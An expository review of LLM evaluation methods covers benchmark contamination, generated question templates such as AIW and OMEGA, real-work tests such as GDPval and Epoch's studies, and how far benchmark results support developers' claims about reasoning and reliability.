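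The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new problems. This is good evidence of inflated scores, but the effect is far too small to explain the gap with AIW. Mistral Large, which almost never solved AIW, was among the leading models that did about equally well on old and new problems. Claude models tended to do slightly better on the new ones.

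Leakage doesn't fully explain the inflated scores either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since a high probability is a possible sign that the model had seen it. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can inflate scores in other ways, for example by collecting training data similar to a benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that does best on it.

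The evidence that leaked questions inflate MMLU scores is mixed. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models on MMLU and on UNED-Access, a private exam set. The models did slightly better on the private exams, so high scores on this kind of test don't require leaked questions. Leaks could still have raised the MMLU scores somewhat, because the private exams may be easier.

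Sánchez Salido and colleagues then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", so a model could no longer succeed by recognising a remembered answer and had to reject all the other options. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model, and several models did worse than chance. It fell more on the public questions than on the private ones, which the researchers take as a sign of partial contamination. But leaked questions can't explain the fall on the private exams, which looks more like a weakness in working by elimination. Models with special training in reasoning showed much less of this weakness.

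### Leakage in the models of 2026

The clearest recent evidence for leakage comes from a coding benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in public software and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

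The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to find out how much of the tasks they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the automated tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

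If exposure explained all 31 successes, it would have added about six percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. The best reported score had risen by that much in the previous six months, so a leak of this size could badly distort comparisons between leading models. It would still be small next to a gap of 80 or 90 percentage points between GSM8K and AIW. OpenAI doesn't estimate the total effect of exposure.

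Results on unpublished physics problems are evidence against the leakage explanation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations from specialists, each with an answer that was hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not publicly available. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it.

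Leaked answers are a poor explanation for this result. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues say they "cannot rule out data leakage". But by the formula above, a model that could solve only half the problems on its own would need to have memorised 96% of the answers to score 98%. Many of the problems adapt published calculations by changing parameters, and Chandra and colleagues think the models have memorised much of the literature. However, knowing a published method and adapting it correctly to a new case is a real ability that physicists also rely on.

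The result is therefore strong evidence that current models can do well on hard tests without leaked questions. It is much weaker evidence of robustness, because each problem appears in only one form. GPT-6 Astra might still fail some of the same calculations with different parameters, a kind of weakness AIW was meant to detect.

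## New tests and the re-examination of developers' claims

In their 2024 preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues call for an "urgent re-assessment" of what language models can do and for joint work on benchmarks that would expose failures like those on AIW. They want simple problems that each test for a particular weakness in reasoning, with enough variations that a model can't pass by memorising answers. They also ask developers to publish the whole process of making a model, including the training data, training code and evaluation procedure. People who can only download a finished model can't find out whether a different mix of training data would have prevented a failure, and those who can only use a model through a company's service may not even know what hidden instructions it receives along with the question.

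The preprint also argues that "models with insufficient basic reasoning are inherently unsafe" because they will make wrong decisions where sound reasoning matters and will produce persuasive explanations for those decisions.

In the 2026 version, Nezhurina and colleagues drop the demand for open training from their discussion. They warn the public about overblown claims without calling the models unsafe. They concentrate on building variation into problem templates so that a benchmark is no longer a fixed list of questions.

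Both versions invoke Popper to argue that benchmark designers should try to refute the claim that a model is strong instead of collecting its successes. This works only if the claim is definite enough to refute. Suppose someone claims that GPT-4 answers every instance of the sibling question correctly at least 90% of the time. GPT-4's near-zero success rate over 60 trials of variation 3 refutes that claim, however well it does on variation 4.

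### Running a test with generated questions

A test of this kind would have five steps:

1. **Write a template and a rule for its answer.** For the sibling question, the template has two blanks, N and M, and the rule is M + 1.
2. **Generate instances.** A program fills in the blanks and computes the answers. It should avoid numbers for which a wrong method gives the right answer. Variation 3 has this flaw, because adding its 4 sisters and 1 brother gives 5, which is correct.
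3. **Write control questions.** These use the same facts but need only some of the skills, as in AIW Light.
4. **Repeat the trials.** The model answers each instance many times, under several types of prompt, and a program extracts the final number.
5. **Report the results for each instance.** The mean should appear beside the spread of the rates and the lowest rate.

Nezhurina and colleagues follow most of these steps themselves, but they chose their variations by hand, and their comparison with MMLU and GSM8K uses only averages.

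The number of instances matters more than the number of trials. With k instances and n trials of each, the variance of the estimated mean is

σ²/k + w/(kn),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates across instances and w is the average of p(1 − p) within them. Suppose a model's true rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which makes w equal to 0.09. Four instances with 30 trials each give a standard error of 0.20. The same 120 trials spread over 24 instances give a standard error of 0.09, and five trials per instance are still enough to reveal large fluctuations.

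The lowest rate needs more care, because with enough instances a model will do badly on some of them by chance. If a model's true rate were 0.9 on each of 100 instances, and the tester ran ten trials of each, the model would have about a 72% chance of scoring 0.6 or lower on at least one instance. Testers should therefore run new trials on the worst instances before they report a failure.

The way the authors found the sibling question also limits what it can measure. They looked through olympiad problems for children aged 7 to 10, wanted something even simpler, and settled on the four variations after several rounds of experiments with the numbers and their order. A counterexample found this way is still valid, but because the authors were looking for a question that would break the models, it can't be used to estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. To estimate that,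 researchers would have to choose a broad set of templates before seeing any results.

The acknowledged lack of diversity comes partly from the original template, which has only 49 combinations when both numbers are between 1 and 7. The same shortcut, M + 1, solves them all. The simulated leak with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that changing the numbers offers little protection once such a template is public. A lasting test would need a steady supply of new templates, some of them kept private.

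### Generated tests since 2024

Other researchers have built more varied tests. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 40 templates in six areas of mathematics, with programs that generate the problems and compute the answers. In one template, the problem is to count the paths across a grid with some cells blocked. Most templates have a setting for complexity, such as the size of the grid. As complexity increased, the accuracy of the leading reasoning models of the time fell to nearly zero.

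That drop has several possible causes. Sun and colleagues read the models' working and found that the models often reached the right answer early, then abandoned it while checking. Some errors came from skipping tedious calculations rather than getting them wrong. For similar reasons, Nezhurina and colleagues object to tests that vary difficulty. They criticise a test based on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because longer solutions give a model more ways to fail, and they keep the difficulty of their own problems fixed.

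Sun and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that changing only the numbers in a problem often leaves the method of solution unchanged and so poses no new challenge. This is true, but it is also why a failure on AIW is so hard to excuse. Templates like AIW better test whether a model applies one method reliably, while OMEGA better shows how far its methods extend. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen models on some of OMEGA's templates. The models improved on harder problems of the same type, but much less on problems that combined two separately learned skills, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new approach.

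Zihan Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, question whether new problems are enough if they come from the same source as the training problems. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, and then compared their test scores with the formula

gap = (T − R) / T,

where T is the score after training on the test set and R is the score after training on the training set. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the scores on GSM8K were 91.8% and 91.1%, a gap of under 1%. On MATH, the copy that had never seen the test questions did slightly better. Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions is no longer a sufficient sign of generalization.

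A more favourable explanation for a small gap is that the model learned methods from the training set that work equally well on the test set. The comparison is also less demanding than it looks, because in this kind of training the model gets feedback only on whether its final answer is right. Practising on the test questions may therefore not teach it many answers that it couldn't already find.

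Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by replacing a familiar mathematical rule with an invented one. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In one example, the model used the normal order of operations even though the problem stated a new one. Unfamiliar rules may make a problem harder, so the drop isn't the same as a fluctuation between equally difficult questions. The experiments also covered only two small models, but they suggest that changing the numbers isn't enough and that a benchmark should include problems on which the habitual method gives the wrong answer.

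### What a failure on AIW refutes

Nezhurina and colleagues also use their problems to challenge claims about particular models. How much a failure refutes depends on what the claim was.

NuminaMath-7B had near-zero success rates on the sibling question over 100 trials per variation. This refutes the natural inference that a competition-winning model can also handle elementary problems, but not the claim that it could solve olympiad-level problems, since it solved 29 of them. A more direct test of that claim would be to change the numbers in those 29 problems and see how many the model still solves.

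The case against o1-mini is stronger. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that this small reasoning model outperformed the larger o1-preview on coding tasks and on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition. According to Nezhurina and colleagues, this led to speculation that o1-mini could match o1-preview as a robust general problem solver. They found that o1-mini's scores fluctuated somewhat on the original question and more on AIW Ext, and that it mostly failed AIW+, while o1-preview did well on all three.

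Because o1-preview could solve the same questions, o1-mini's weaker results are hard to blame on the questions' wording or on their being unsuitable for language models. The results show that the two models were not equally capable in general. They do not contradict OpenAI's comparison, since AIW+ tests neither competition mathematics nor coding. The size of the difference also depends on the question, because o1-mini did considerably better on Colleague Circles than on AIW+.

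The claims about Command R+ and DBRX, a model from the company Mosaic, are much vaguer. Nezhurina and colleagues cite announcements of "key business-critical capabilities" and suitability for "real-world enterprise use cases". Command R+ never solved the sibling question, and DBRX got it right only 11% of the time. These results count against any suggestion that the models reason reliably about a few facts in a prompt. They should have worried a company that wanted a model to work out from a short description which relatives can claim a benefit. But a model can fail AIW and still be useful for summarising reports or drafting emails, so only tests on business tasks could refute the marketing as a whole.

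### Tests based on real work

Evaluators have since built several such tests. OpenAI introduced one, GDPval, in September 2025. OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan told Axios that the company could finally measure performance in the real world, "not just on academic tests" (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). In blind comparisons on 220 tasks, graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as at least as good as a human expert's 47.6% of the time.

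Models score much lower on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the test came out, the best model matched or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

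Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why they expected the results to differ from benchmark scores. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools. The leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch applies to human work.

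In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

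The 17-point difference doesn't mean that the index is wrong or that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. An overall score can also hide that each model is stronger in a different subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's index by subject for the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering.

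Developers' current claims need to be examined as carefully as the older ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's results contradict that claim if it is meant to cover research and design work in general, but it could still be true of many other tasks.

Work tasks are a better guide to usefulness than AIW, but they don't replace testing a model on repeated variations of the same problem. An average of 65%, like an MMLU score, doesn't show whether a model always does the same parts of a job well or different parts each time. An employer could plan around consistent weaknesses much more easily than unpredictable ones.

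### Peak ability and reliability

In the 2026 paper, Nezhurina and colleagues write that current models "are not capable of strong generalization and robust reasoning". They had tested models released up to 2025. By the end of 2026, the claim about generalization no longer held for the best models.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. As the table gets larger, the number of additions and multiplications needed stays manageable for the determinant, but the proofs show that it grows too fast for the permanent. Both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

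Nobody had a proof to leak, so leaked answers can't explain this result, and the proofs are an extreme example of generalization. By Popper's principle, a clear success refutes the claim that a model can't succeed, just as a clear failure refutes the claim that it always does.

A proof is much weaker evidence of reliability, because it takes only one successful attempt. If a model has probability p of finding a proof on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one in k attempts is

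1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. A proof checker can discard the failures, so a model that fails 99 times out of 100 could still settle a famous problem. The same failure rate would make it useless to someone who asks an ordinary question once and can't check the answer. The real success rate may have been higher, but it can't be determined from a finished proof alone.

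Some evidence of wider ability comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar environments they have to explore. It is unrelated to the school science test called ARC. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had beaten the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. Success across so many levels is better evidence of reliability than a single proof, although it comes from one kind of task.

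The remaining weaknesses may also differ in kind from those AIW detects. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the newest models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits Epoch's finding that models struggled to identify what mattered in a piece of research. A template like AIW can't easily test for this because it needs a correct answer that a program can compute. Epoch relies on people to grade the work, which makes it much more expensive to repeat each task in dozens of variations.
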